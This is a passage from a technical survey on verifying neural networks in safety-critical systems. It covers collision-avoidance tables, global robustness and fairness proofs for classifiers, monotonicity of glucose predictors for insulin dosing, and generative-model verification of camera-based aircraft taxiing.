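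Much of this reduction comes from dropping the scores, but a plain list of advisories would still take about 90 MB per table. The five diagrams cover roughly 200 times as many grid points as the HorizontalCAS safety net and use about two and a half times the memory. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds per advisory on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. The diagrams also make verification simpler, because a program can check a property by combining the diagram with the property's conditions and searching for any grid point that violates them.

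The main drawback is that the diagrams discard the scores. When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu combines the scores from each encounter to choose a single advisory, so the diagrams work only for one intruder at a time. Christensen and colleagues' final networks have the same limitation because they learn only which advisory is best. Networks trained on the scores, like those in Damour and colleagues' safety net, could in principle handle several intruders, but agreement on the best advisory would not show that their scores are accurate enough to combine.

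### Distance from the full ACAS X

Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the published standards. In HorizontalCAS, both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, about 1,013 feet per second. HorizontalCAS covers ranges up to 56,000 feet, compared with about 85,000 in the standard. It has five fixed advisories, whereas the full system can also direct an aircraft towards a particular track and coordinate with the other aircraft. VerticalCAS covers climb and descent rates up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 in the standard, and has nine advisories, compared with about 14.

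They estimate that a similar grid for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points for each horizontal network (about 22,000 times the current number) and 130 million for each vertical one (about 32 times). If the networks made errors at the same rate and each stored point took as much space, the stores would grow to about 34 GiB and 7 GiB, more than the 4 GiB table they are meant to replace. A compact format would shrink the stores considerably, but a more complicated table could also cause more errors. Christensen and colleagues describe their results as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of the size of a certified system.

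## Global robustness for classifiers with named inputs

Unlike the collision-avoidance networks, which had a lookup table to imitate, most classifiers have only a set of labelled examples, so for most inputs nobody knows the right label in advance. Global robustness doesn't require knowing the right labels, because it only compares the network's outputs for nearby inputs.

### Why the strict version fails

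A simple classifier might have one input x, a score of x for "high risk" and a score of 0 for "low risk". It chooses the label with the higher score, so positive inputs are high risk and negative ones are low risk. The strict version of global robustness requires any two inputs within a distance δ of each other to get the same label. For δ = 0.01, the inputs 0.001 and −0.001 violate this requirement, and for any smaller δ, a closer pair on opposite sides of 0 also violates it.

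Better training cannot solve this. If a classifier labels some input a "high risk" and another input b "low risk", then on any path from a to b in steps no longer than δ, the label must change at some step. The inputs at the two ends of that step are within δ of each other but have different labels, which violates the requirement. This holds for every classifier that uses two labels, as long as its inputs can vary without gaps.

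*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) constructs an exception, which it describes as very artificial, where both scores equal ½ across a strip of width 1 between the two classes. Either label counts as acceptable within the strip.

### Weaker requirements that a network can meet

One alternative is to limit the change in each score, as Katz and colleagues did. The example passes with a limit of δ. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, object that such a limit does not capture whether the label changes, which is what matters for a classifier. However, if no score can change by more than ε, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2ε, so an input whose best score leads by more than 2ε keeps its label.

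Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, instead let the network answer "no decision" near a boundary. Let K_i be an upper bound on how much score i can change per unit of input. If class j has the highest score, the network also computes

y_none = the largest value, over all other classes i, of y_i + (K_i + K_j)δ/2

and declines to decide unless the best score is higher than this. In the example, with δ = 0.2, the classifier makes no decision between −0.1 and 0.1, so inputs with different labels are always more than 0.2 apart. The network has the property by construction and needs no verifier. A network that declined every input would have it too, so Leino and colleagues also train for accuracy. On images of handwritten digits, they could guarantee robustness for 63% of the test images while also classifying them correctly.

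A third option is to compare only records with the same categorical values. A categorical input, such as type of housing, has a few separate values. Athavale and colleagues point out a limitation of earlier fairness verifiers that divided the input space this way. Within one combination of categories, inputs such as age and income still vary continuously, so the walk from one label to another still leads to a violation. The restriction is enough on its own only if the categories alone determine the label.

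*Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead examines the shape of each class's region. The method searches for small isolated patches and thin protrusions, where wrong labels are likely, but the user must decide what counts as small or thin. It also needs a special type of network to keep the number of cases manageable.

Most of the work described below uses the network's confidence. A function called softmax turns the scores z₁, …, z_n into positive numbers that add up to 1:

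softmax(z)_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_n)).

The confidence is the largest of these numbers. In the example, it is 0.5 at the boundary and reaches 0.75 when x is about 1.1 or −1.1. Athavale and colleagues' 2024 paper requires that

for all x, x′: x and x′ are close, and conf(f(x)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

Two records are close if their categories match and each numerical input differs by no more than its own tolerance. In the 2024 version, the confidence has to exceed the threshold κ for only one of the two records. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weaker version in which it must exceed κ for both. With δ = 1.5 and κ = 0.75, the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 violate the 2024 version but not the weaker one, because the confidence at −0.4 is only about 0.6. The weaker version makes sense if a person reviews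 every low-confidence result. If the system acts on all its labels, the weaker version leaves out label changes that could cause harm.

However, confidence is an unreliable measure. Multiplying both scores in the example by 10 changes no label, but for δ = 1.5 it raises the lowest threshold at which the 2024 version holds from about 0.82 to more than 0.9999. Dividing the scores by 10 instead lowers that threshold to about 0.54. A low threshold therefore means little unless the network's confidence matches how often it is right.

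### Checking two runs at once

The 2024 method uses self-composition, with one copy of the network for x, another for x′, and constraints that keep the two inputs close. For each class i, the verifier searches for a pair of inputs where the first copy predicts class i with high confidence and the second predicts another class.

For the one-input classifier with δ = 1.5, a binary search for the lowest safe threshold goes as follows:

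| Threshold κ | First input must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | counterexample |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | counterexample, such as 1.1 and −0.4 |
| 0.875 | 1.95 | proved |
| 0.8125 | 1.47 | counterexample |

The second input must be negative, so a counterexample exists only if the number in the middle column is below 1.5. The exact answer is about 0.818.

Larger networks need a way to handle softmax, which is curved. Athavale and colleagues use Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that works with linear conditions, ReLUs and maxima. They first bound the confidence using only the lead d of the best score over the second best. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and n classes,

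σ(d − ln(n − 1)) ≤ confidence ≤ σ(d).

The confidence equals the lower bound when all the other scores are tied, and approaches the upper bound when one of them is far above the rest. For three scores with a lead of 2, the bounds are 0.787 and 0.881. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.787, while 2, 0 and −5 give 0.880. The program replaces the curve σ with 35 straight segments that differ from it by at most 0.005.

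Apart from this small error, the gap between the bounds for n classes is at most (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is 0 for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To certify a threshold, the verifier must run at a threshold lower by this amount. The method therefore becomes less precise as the number of classes grows, and Athavale and colleagues limit it to five classes.

### Results on tables of personal records

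The four datasets in the 2024 paper are tables of personal records, and none is medical.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Accuracy | Robust above a confidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | good or bad credit risk | 71% | 0.75 |
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 77% | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | risk of reoffending, in three classes | 74% | 0.5 |
| Law School | passing the bar exam | 94% | 0.5 |

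According to the 2024 paper, the networks had up to 50 neurons, but the 2026 paper, which has the same first author, gives the limit as 15 ReLUs. The proofs for the last three datasets took at most 50 seconds each, and the whole search for German Credit took 45 seconds. If the COMPAS figure is the value at which the verifier ran, the guarantee for the COMPAS network starts at about 0.67, because that network has three classes.

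The results for Adult and Law School are less impressive than they look, because the networks may have passed by largely ignoring the numerical inputs. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 excludes only exact ties, and the property is almost the same as the strict version. A network can satisfy it only if, within each combination of categories, changes in the numerical inputs almost never change the label.

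The same method can check fairness by comparing records that differ only in a sensitive attribute. The strict version is achievable here because recorded gender does not change in small steps. The German Credit network passed for gender and age at a confidence threshold of 0.5, and each check took 10 to 12 seconds. The COMPAS network failed for gender at every threshold tested. For ethnicity, Marabou found a pair of records that the network labelled differently, with a confidence of 0.969 in one of the labels. Marabou proved fairness for ethnicity only above 0.999, after almost three hours.

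In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that they could not reproduce the 2024 run times and that some of their attempts took minutes. They also note that the 2024 paper did not check whether any input reaches the reported thresholds. If none does, the property holds without guaranteeing robustness for any input.

Their own networks replace weights and ReLUs with logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and applies one of 16 operations, such as "and". Each numerical input is rounded into one of at most 20 buckets, and the codes for neighbouring buckets differ by one bit. With five buckets, the third might be 11100 and the fourth 11110. The confidence is the fraction of the 1s in the output that belong to the winning class. The network and its confidence can then be written as a true-or-false formula, so a standard logic solver can check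 two copies of the network without approximating softmax. Because the rounding is part of the network, this avoids the gap between rounded and original systems in Bak and Tran's proofs.

Kresse and colleagues tested networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on the same four datasets and a five-class version of Adult. Accuracy mostly matched or exceeded that in the 2024 paper. In the fairness tests, nearly all the searches finished within eight hours, except those for German Credit networks with more than 100 gates per layer. In the robustness tests on the two-class Adult data, no input reached the thresholds found for tolerances of four or five buckets, so those guarantees applied to no inputs.

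### Larger networks

Bounding two copies of a network separately loses information about how their values are related. Suppose x and x′ both lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Bounding ReLU(x) and ReLU(x′) separately puts each in [0, 1], so these bounds allow a difference anywhere from −1 to 1. But a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the true difference is at most 0.1. Several newer verifiers track such relations through the network.

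Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen verify global robustness for image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons. Their program, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest lead of the top score over the second-best that guarantees the label stays the same under a given change, such as blackening a small square. It tightens upper and lower bounds on this lead as it runs, so it can give valid bounds whenever it stops. After three hours, the bounds were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

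TwoSafe, a 2026 tool by Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, carries bounds on the difference through the layers and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. The table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved robustness within two hours when each rescaled input could change by 0.001. The researchers tested no threshold below 0.6.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | One input confident | Both inputs confident |
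|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 4 | 7 | 0.6 (1.3 seconds) | 0.6 (2.0 seconds) |
| Particle physics | 16 | 80 | 0.9 (0.7 seconds) | 0.8 (58 seconds) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.7 (6,742 seconds) | 0.6 (6,914 seconds) |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.6 (1.4 seconds) | 0.6 (11 seconds) |

The ACAS Xu proof is global only within the region that property 1 covers, where the intruder is distant and much slower. That region is about one part in 5,000 of the network's input space.

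*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to limiting the change in score. Its program, SABRE, uses branch-and-bound but splits on whether a neuron's value is larger in the first run or the second, rather than on whether a ReLU is active. On 230 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of seven minutes each, bound propagation alone solved 42. Of the rest, SABRE solved 67, while two versions that split on individual ReLUs solved 12 and 9.

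Bound propagation and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, which used networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. The larger networks classify images, and for these Fukuda and colleagues compare only pairs of images close to a chosen image. Each pixel may differ from that chosen image by at most 12/256, so these results are not global in the usual sense.

### When a global specification is feasible

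These cases suggest four conditions for a useful global specification: few inputs, known ranges, a meaningful distance for each input, and an expert who can say which properties must hold.

Having few inputs helps people specify a property more than it speeds up verification. TwoSafe took 1.4 seconds on the activity network, which has 561 inputs, but almost two hours on an ACAS Xu network with five inputs, and that covered only part of their range. The ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, and the activity network's training favoured small weights, which tends to make verification easier. However fast the verifier is, someone has to choose a sensible range and tolerance for each input, and few experts could do that for 561 sensor measurements.

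Ranges are easy to set for aircraft speeds, which have physical limits, but loan amounts have no natural maximum. A future loan application may fall outside a range based on past ones.

In ACAS Xu, a change of 0.001 in a rescaled input corresponds to about 60 feet, a third of a degree or one foot per second, depending on the input. An engineer can compare each of these with the error of the relevant sensor, and the 2024 definition allows a separate tolerance for each input. In a credit application, it is much less clear how large a change in the loan amount should leave the decision unchanged.

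A table of medical data could meet all four conditions. Age, blood pressure and blood potassium have units and plausible ranges, and laboratories know roughly how much repeated measurements vary. A doctor could reasonably require that variation of this size never reverse a classifier's confident diagnosis.

None of the studies above tests such a table. The closest is the activity network, which uses the kind of sensors found in health care and assisted living. *VNN* (2023) covers networks that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heart rhythms, but their inputs are recorded signals. Meeting the conditions would not guarantee a proof either, since ACAS Xu nearly meets them and nobody has yet proved global robustness over its full input space.

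### Impossible records, linked inputs and stable errors

A range for each input also admits combinations that never occur, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A proof remains valid because it covers these records as well as the real ones, but a counterexample may be one of the impossible records, and the lowest safe threshold may be higher than real records require. With named inputs, an engineer can exclude many such cases by adding a condition, such as that work experience cannot exceed age minus 15. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen cannot exclude images of pure noise this way.

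A proof can also miss real cases when inputs are linked. For example, a table might contain weight, height and body mass index (weight divided by height squared). If someone 1.75 metres tall is weighed 5 kilograms too heavy, the index rises by 1.6. A specification that allows an error of 5 kilograms in weight but only 1 in the index excludes this mistake, yet includes pairs in which weight changes and the index does not. Calculating the index from weight and height solves this problem. Links that are only statistical are harder to handle. A network can pass the fairness test for ethnicity and still treat ethnic groups differently because other inputs vary with ethnicity.

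A stable network can also be wrong. In the German Credit data, 700 of the 1,000 people are good risks, so a network that classified everyone as a good risk would be perfectly robust and 70% accurate, one percentage point below the network in the 2024 paper. Robustness proofs should therefore be reported with accuracy figures, and preferably with a specification that also covers how the output should change. Experts can supply one for some medical inputs, for example that more insulin must never raise the predicted glucose level.

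## Glucose prediction for insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a low glucose level that can lead to seizures, coma or death within hours. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages organs over years. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

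An artificial pancreas automates insulin dosing. A sensor measures glucose every five minutes, a program decides how much insulin to give, and a pump delivers it. The pump supplies a steady background flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or high readings. Many of these programs predict glucose, because injected insulin can take up to 90 minutes to start working and stays active for hours. Nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, so a person who gets too much has to eat sugar.

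### How a prediction becomes a dose

Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, built such a controller from small networks. They used 40 nights of records from each of 17 patients to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead, based on the previous three hours of readings and doses. Training succeeded for 15 patients, with an average error of about 7 mg/dL.

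The controller uses three neural networks for each patient. One predicts average glucose, one predicts a high level that glucose should exceed only 5% of the time, and one predicts a low level that it should stay above 80% of the time. Every five minutes, an optimiser searches for a series of doses that brings the average forecast close to 140 mg/dL while keeping the low forecast above 70 and the high forecast below 210. The pump delivers the first dose, and the search starts again with the next reading. If no series meets all the limits, the controller drops some of them, and as a last resort it returns to basal insulin or stops the pump.

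In simulations based on the patients' data, glucose was in the target range 69% of the time, and about 3 runs in 100 led to hypoglycaemia. However, the simulated patient was a second network trained on the same records, so it could share the controller's mistakes. The optimiser also relies entirely on the networks to predict the effect of each dose. If they wrongly predict that insulin raises glucose, the optimiser may give insulin when it should stop.

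### More insulin must not raise the prediction

Nobody can list the correct prediction for every possible history of readings and doses, but physiology does determine the direction of insulin's effect. Let G be the recent glucose readings, I and I′ two lists of recent doses, and N the network's prediction. The specification is

for all G, I, I′: I ≤ I′ ⇒ N(G, I′) ≤ N(G, I),

where I ≤ I′ means that no dose is smaller in the second list. A function with this property is monotonic (here, non-increasing) in insulin. Like global robustness, the property compares two runs of the network.

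A model can predict well and still violate it. Suppose a person takes 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. Over the next hour, each 10 grams raises glucose by 30 mg/dL and each unit lowers it by 10, since most of the insulin acts later. The model receives glucose and insulin but not meals. In the records, each unit comes with a net rise of 20, so training could produce

N(G, I) = G + 20I.

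The model's predictions are exactly right after every meal, and also between meals if the person takes no bolus and glucose stays level. Suppose glucose is 60 and the person is not eating. The model predicts 60 without insulin and 120 with 3 units, so a controller aiming for 120 gives 3 units. Glucose actually falls to 30, a life-threatening level, and some of the insulin has yet to act.

The same model could be useful in a system that only warns of high or low glucose, because a bolus is a good sign that someone is about to eat. The specification matters when a program uses the model to compare doses.

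### What ordinary training produced

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked this property on networks trained with clinical trial data. The data cover about 38 days for each of 24 or 29 people (the paper gives both figures). The networks predict glucose 60 minutes ahead from seven glucose readings and seven insulin values covering the previous half hour.

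The check uses two copies of the network that receive the same inputs except for one insulin dose, which is up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. A mixed-integer linear program, in which a variable of 0 or 1 represents the state of each ReLU, finds the largest possible difference between the two predictions. If the second copy's prediction can never be higher, the property holds for that dose. Glucose may take any value from 40 to 400 mg/dL and change by up to 25 mg/dL between readings. The tested dose ranges from 0 to 5 units, so 50 steps of 0.1 units cover the largest increase. The other six doses are at most 0.1 units.

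| Model | Typical error (mg/dL) | Within 20% of true value | Monotonic in insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: ordinary network | 46 | 63% | no |
| M2: separate first layers for glucose and insulin | 47 | 62% | no |
| M3: M2 with limits on the signs of its weights | 46 | 61% | yes |
| Forecast of no change | 56 | 58% | yes, because it ignores insulin |

Both networks with ordinary training broke the rule. In the worst cases, 0.1 units of extra insulin raised the prediction by about 25 mg/dL.

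The first counterexamples contained glucose patterns that patients rarely show, so Kushner and colleagues repeated the check with 10,800 glucose histories from the trial and varied only the insulin. The worst violations were almost as large. In one history, glucose falls from 81 to 72 in 25 minutes and then to 43. M2 predicts 181 an hour later. If the dose given 15 minutes earlier is 0.31 units instead of 0.21, it predicts 208. The last drop, of 29 in five minutes, is larger than the first check allowed and may be a sensor error, but a controller would have to act on that reading too.

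Kushner and colleagues had removed records in which a meal fell between the last input and the predicted value. Meals that were eaten shortly before the last input or never logged may still have misled the networks. The violations were smallest when glucose was high, probably because people with high glucose often take insulin without eating, which shows the insulin's effect more clearly. They were much larger at normal and low levels, where extra insulin is most dangerous. Only 6% of the training readings were low.

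### Monotonic by construction

In M3, the weights from the insulin inputs to the first layer cannot be positive, and the weights in later layers cannot be negative. During training, the program sets any weight with the wrong sign to zero. A ReLU never turns an increase into a decrease, so more insulin can only lower the output or leave it unchanged. For example, if a hidden node is h = ReLU(5 − 2I) and the output is 100 + 10h, the output is 130 for 1 unit of insulin, 110 for 2 units and 100 for 3 or more. The guarantee requires no search for counterexamples and covers all inputs, including two large boluses within half an hour, which the check of M1 and M2 left out.

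The share of predictions within 20% of the true value fell by at most two percentage points. This small drop is not very surprising. About 98% of the insulin values in the data were below 0.1 units, so a network can get the effect of a bolus badly wrong with little change in its average error. For the same reason, good accuracy is weak evidence that a network is suitable for dosing.

All three networks were also rather inaccurate. With a typical error of 46 mg/dL, the true value behind a forecast of 110 mg/dL could be 64 mg/dL, which is hypoglycaemia.

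### Forecasters in 2026

Later work has found the same fault in newer models. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, tested seven forecasters on virtual patients from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts for this kind of testing. They changed the planned insulin, kept meals and history the same, and compared the predicted effect on glucose after four hours with the simulated effect. For changes in basal insulin, six of the seven models predicted the wrong direction in more than 90% of cases, and the seventh model's predictions did not respond to insulin at all. The six did better on boluses, predicting the right direction in 48% to 86% of cases.

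Namazi and Shakeri suggest that the models learned from the existing controller's behaviour, which is to give more insulin when glucose is high or rising. As a result, more basal insulin was correlated with higher glucose later in the simulated training records (0.45). When the researchers changed the dose themselves, the correlation was −0.93. Automatic pumps may therefore produce plenty of training data in which insulin appears to raise glucose.

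One remedy is to add physiology to the training. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, penalise a network for disagreeing with a simple equation:

rate of change of glucose = −k(G − G_b) − S × (active insulin) + c × (active carbohydrate).

G_b is the level a person's glucose tends to return to, k is the speed of return, and S and c, which cannot be negative, measure the effects of insulin and carbohydrate. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on records from 25 people and tested it by adding a 2-unit bolus when glucose was high. The prediction fell or stayed the same in 85% of cases (the median across patients and settings), compared with 71% for the same network without the penalty. When they raised the amount of active insulin instead, the figure was 57%.

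The equation on its own always gives the right direction, but its predictions were less accurate than the network's. The penalty makes violations less common but does not rule them out. Neither of these 2026 studies tested a network with sign limits like M3's.

*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a formal check of eight other requirements on the inputs and outputs of a small glucose-prediction network trained on 30 virtual patients.

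### Why the right direction does not give a safe dose

A monotonic model can still lead to an overdose if it underestimates insulin's effect. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the 2-unit bolus lowered the median one-hour forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL. They propose their model for early warnings, not dosing, but a controller that relied on this figure to lower glucose by 60 mg/dL within the hour would give about 31 units, a dangerous overdose for most people. The forecast of no change in the table above is an extreme case because it satisfies the specification but gives no information about any dose.

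Namazi and Shakeri tested dose selection directly by having each model choose the best of 14 bolus options, judged by simulated glucose risk over four hours. The model that most often predicted the direction of a bolus's effect correctly (86% of cases) picked the best option only 6% of the time. The most successful model picked it 31% of the time. Always choosing the same option would have been right 47.5% of the time, though that option was selected afterwards from the test results. The risk scoring may favour large doses because it leaves out any hypoglycaemia after the four hours.

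A stronger specification could also limit the size of the effect:

a ≤ N(G, I) − N(G, I + 1 unit) ≤ b.

The same check with two copies of the network would work, but a and b are hard to choose because insulin sensitivity varies between people and within one person, for example during exercise.

### Sensors, meals, exercise and patients

M3's guarantee holds for any glucose readings, but M3 does not correct wrong ones. If the sensor shows 150 when glucose is 80, a controller will choose a dose for 150. Dutta and colleagues also found that in about a third of their simulations based on patient data, the predictions began to swing up and down by growing amounts, often after a sudden jump in the readings that probably came from recalibrating the sensor. M3 also has no input for meals or exercise, and it does not account for insulin given more than half an hour earlier, although that insulin may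 still be active.

Another approach is to limit how much insulin any network can deliver. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) pair a neural network with a simple controller that reacts only to measured glucose and past insulin. The network can deliver at most three hours' worth of basal insulin more than the simple controller would. The researchers proved key parts of the dosing software correct, including a calculation that allows for the sensor maker's stated error limits. In tests on 21 virtual patients, a network that gave ten times the proper dose kept the patients hypoglycaemic throughout. With the limit in place, the patients spent 78% of the time in the target range, compared with 88% under proper dosing.

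For someone who needs 1 unit of basal insulin an hour, the limit still allows an excess of 3 units, as much as the wrong dose in the earlier example. Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a bad prediction can still cause low glucose. GlucOS therefore also compares the actual change in glucose with the expected change. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, as it may during exercise, the system stops the pump. After two hours, it alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. The system cannot undo the effect of insulin already given. One person had used the full system since November 2023.

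To account for differences between patients, *SENTIL* (2026) checks an insulin pump model on 1,000 simulated days with random variation in insulin sensitivity, digestion, body weight and sensor noise. Because the check is statistical, even 1,000 days without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that failures occur on fewer than about 0.3% of days, or roughly one day a year.

A proof for the whole system requires a model of the patient, just as one for collision avoidance requires a model of both aircraft. Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, used a detailed model of glucose and insulin in the body to study a simple, non-neural controller that switches between preset infusion rates. A neural controller has since been tested in people, in a randomised trial cited by *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive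 Control* (2025). But none of the studies described here proves that a neural network doses insulin safely over time.

Researchers have come closer with an antibiotic. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network to choose doses of vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network must satisfy

current concentration + highest rise the new dose can cause ≤ safe limit.

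A verifier checks this for the network, and a separate proof shows that the concentration then stays within the limit after any number of doses. The proof relies on a simplified patient model whose constants must be known for each patient. Its running total also leaves out any drug already in the blood when treatment starts.

Insulin is harder to handle this way than vancomycin. A vancomycin controller can always prevent an overdose by giving nothing, which lets the concentration fall. An insulin dose that is safe before a meal may be dangerous if the patient does not eat or goes for a run, and a pump that stops for too long puts the patient at risk from high glucose.

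## Camera-based taxiing and landing

A camera can do some of the work of the instruments that guide an aircraft on the ground or towards a runway. Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet, for example, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. Ideally, engineers would prove that these estimates are nearly right for every picture the camera could take, but, as with other images, nobody can specify that set precisely. Researchers have used three substitutes: images generated by a second neural network, small changes to individual pictures, and statistics on how often the network is wrong.

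### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a small network for the same taxiing task. (The first author is Sydney Katz, who also led the probabilistic analysis of VerticalCAS.) The camera sits on the wing of a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second, and its pictures come from a flight simulator. Software reduces each picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels. From these the network estimates the distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ, in degrees. The steering angle is then

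φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft that is 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre.

A generative adversarial network replaces the camera. One network, the generator, learns to produce images, while another learns to tell them apart from training images. The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, extra numbers that account for differences between pictures taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Katz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Most verifiers could not handle this network, so the researchers trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 ReLUs, to copy it.

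Feeding the generator's output into the taxiing network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. Engineers can then state its requirements in metres and degrees. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles in each cell over all allowed latent values. They then used these limits to compute which cells the aircraft could reach, much as Julian and Kochenderfer did for HorizontalCAS.

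The runway extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline. The aircraft provably stays on it from any starting position if the heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for some states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little room to turn. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set (the states it could be in) shrinks to a small region near the centre. This set stops changing after 16 seconds, so the guarantee holds indefinitely.

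The computed set was still much larger than necessary. For each cell, the method combined the largest heading error with the largest steering angle, although the controller steers further back when the heading error is larger. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, accounted for this relationship by analysing the generator, the controller and the aircraft's motion together, over several time steps at once. The final reachable set from the older method was 175% larger than theirs.

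### What generated images leave out

Because these proofs cover only generated images, Katz and colleagues tested how well the generator represents the simulator's images. They found the closest generated image for each training image. The worst match differed slightly in the angle of the runway's edge line. Another generator they trained differently produced only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out the dashes.

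Even if the generated images closely match real ones, the guarantee does not cover a real image that differs slightly from all of them unless the controller is also robust to that difference. The comparison also used simulator images of one stretch of runway, so a good result does not show that the match would hold in rain, in darkness or at another airport.

A generator can also produce images that no camera would take. Katz and colleagues noticed faulty images near the ends of the latent range and narrowed it from ±1 to ±0.8 after their first verification results. The narrower range avoids false alarms, but nobody can say which real conditions correspond to ±0.8.

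Fijalkow and Gupta had found the same problem with handwritten digits in *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* (2019). When five people looked at 100 generated digits, four of the images were unrecognisable or misidentified. The choice of generator also mattered. Classifiers that were about 99.8% accurate on ordinary test images were only about 93% accurate on images from a generator trained on rotated, slanted and shifted digits.

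One remedy is to give the latent variables a physical meaning. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a generator that takes quantities such as lighting as inputs, so a range of latent values corresponds to a range of conditions. On unseen taxiing images from the simulator, its typical pixel error was 0.032, compared with 0.041 for Katz and colleagues' generator of the same size.

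Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification method on a car that must stop before an obstacle. Using an existing generator of grey images, they decided all 10,000 cells of starting states, finding that 6,536 were safe and 3,464 contained a failure. Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 undecided. Using their own generator and colour images, Akinwande and colleagues have decided just over 80% of the cells so far, with a simpler design for the part of the perception network that estimates distance. The original design was more than twice as accurate, but in a test limited to 10 hours on a graphics processor, they verified only 10 cells with it, compared with 120 with the simpler one. They trained and tested the generators only on simulated images, and no formal result connects the generators to a real camera.

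Another option is to model the camera with geometry instead of learning a model from its images. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for landing by connecting a model of how the runway appears in the image to the network that steers the aircraft. Geometry can predict where the runway's edges appear in the image, but Cai and colleagues consider such models unsuitable for complex scenes.

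### Small changes to a known picture

Local robustness needs no camera model. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, checked an Airbus prototype that sorts objects seen while taxiing into aircraft, vehicles, people and "negative" (no object). The network has about 8,000 ReLUs and takes images of 32 × 32 pixels. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the researchers checked only those. They used three perturbation sets, where x is a pixel's original value:

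- Noise: each pixel may change independently by up to ε.
- Brightness: every pixel becomes x + b, with the same b between −β and β.
- Contrast: every pixel becomes μ + c(x − μ), where μ is a fixed average brightness and c lies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

Brightness and contrast each have one unknown, b or c, so the researchers could add it to the network as an extra input. Noise has one unknown per pixel. The checks for noise and brightness exceeded the limit of 80 hours per image on 48 images.

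The classifier was about equally robust to changes in brightness and contrast but much more sensitive to noise. Some of this difference is unavoidable. A brightness change of up to 0.1 is also a permitted noise pattern when ε is 0.1, so a network cannot be more robust to noise than to brightness changes of the same size. Elboher and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce some of the noise from a camera but cannot control outdoor light.

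### Keeping a box around the runway

A landing system must also find the runway in the picture. An object detector does this by drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around it. The usual measure of accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover:

IoU = shared area / (predicted area + true area − shared area).

If the boxes have areas of 6 and 9 and share an area of 1, the IoU is 1/14. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1.

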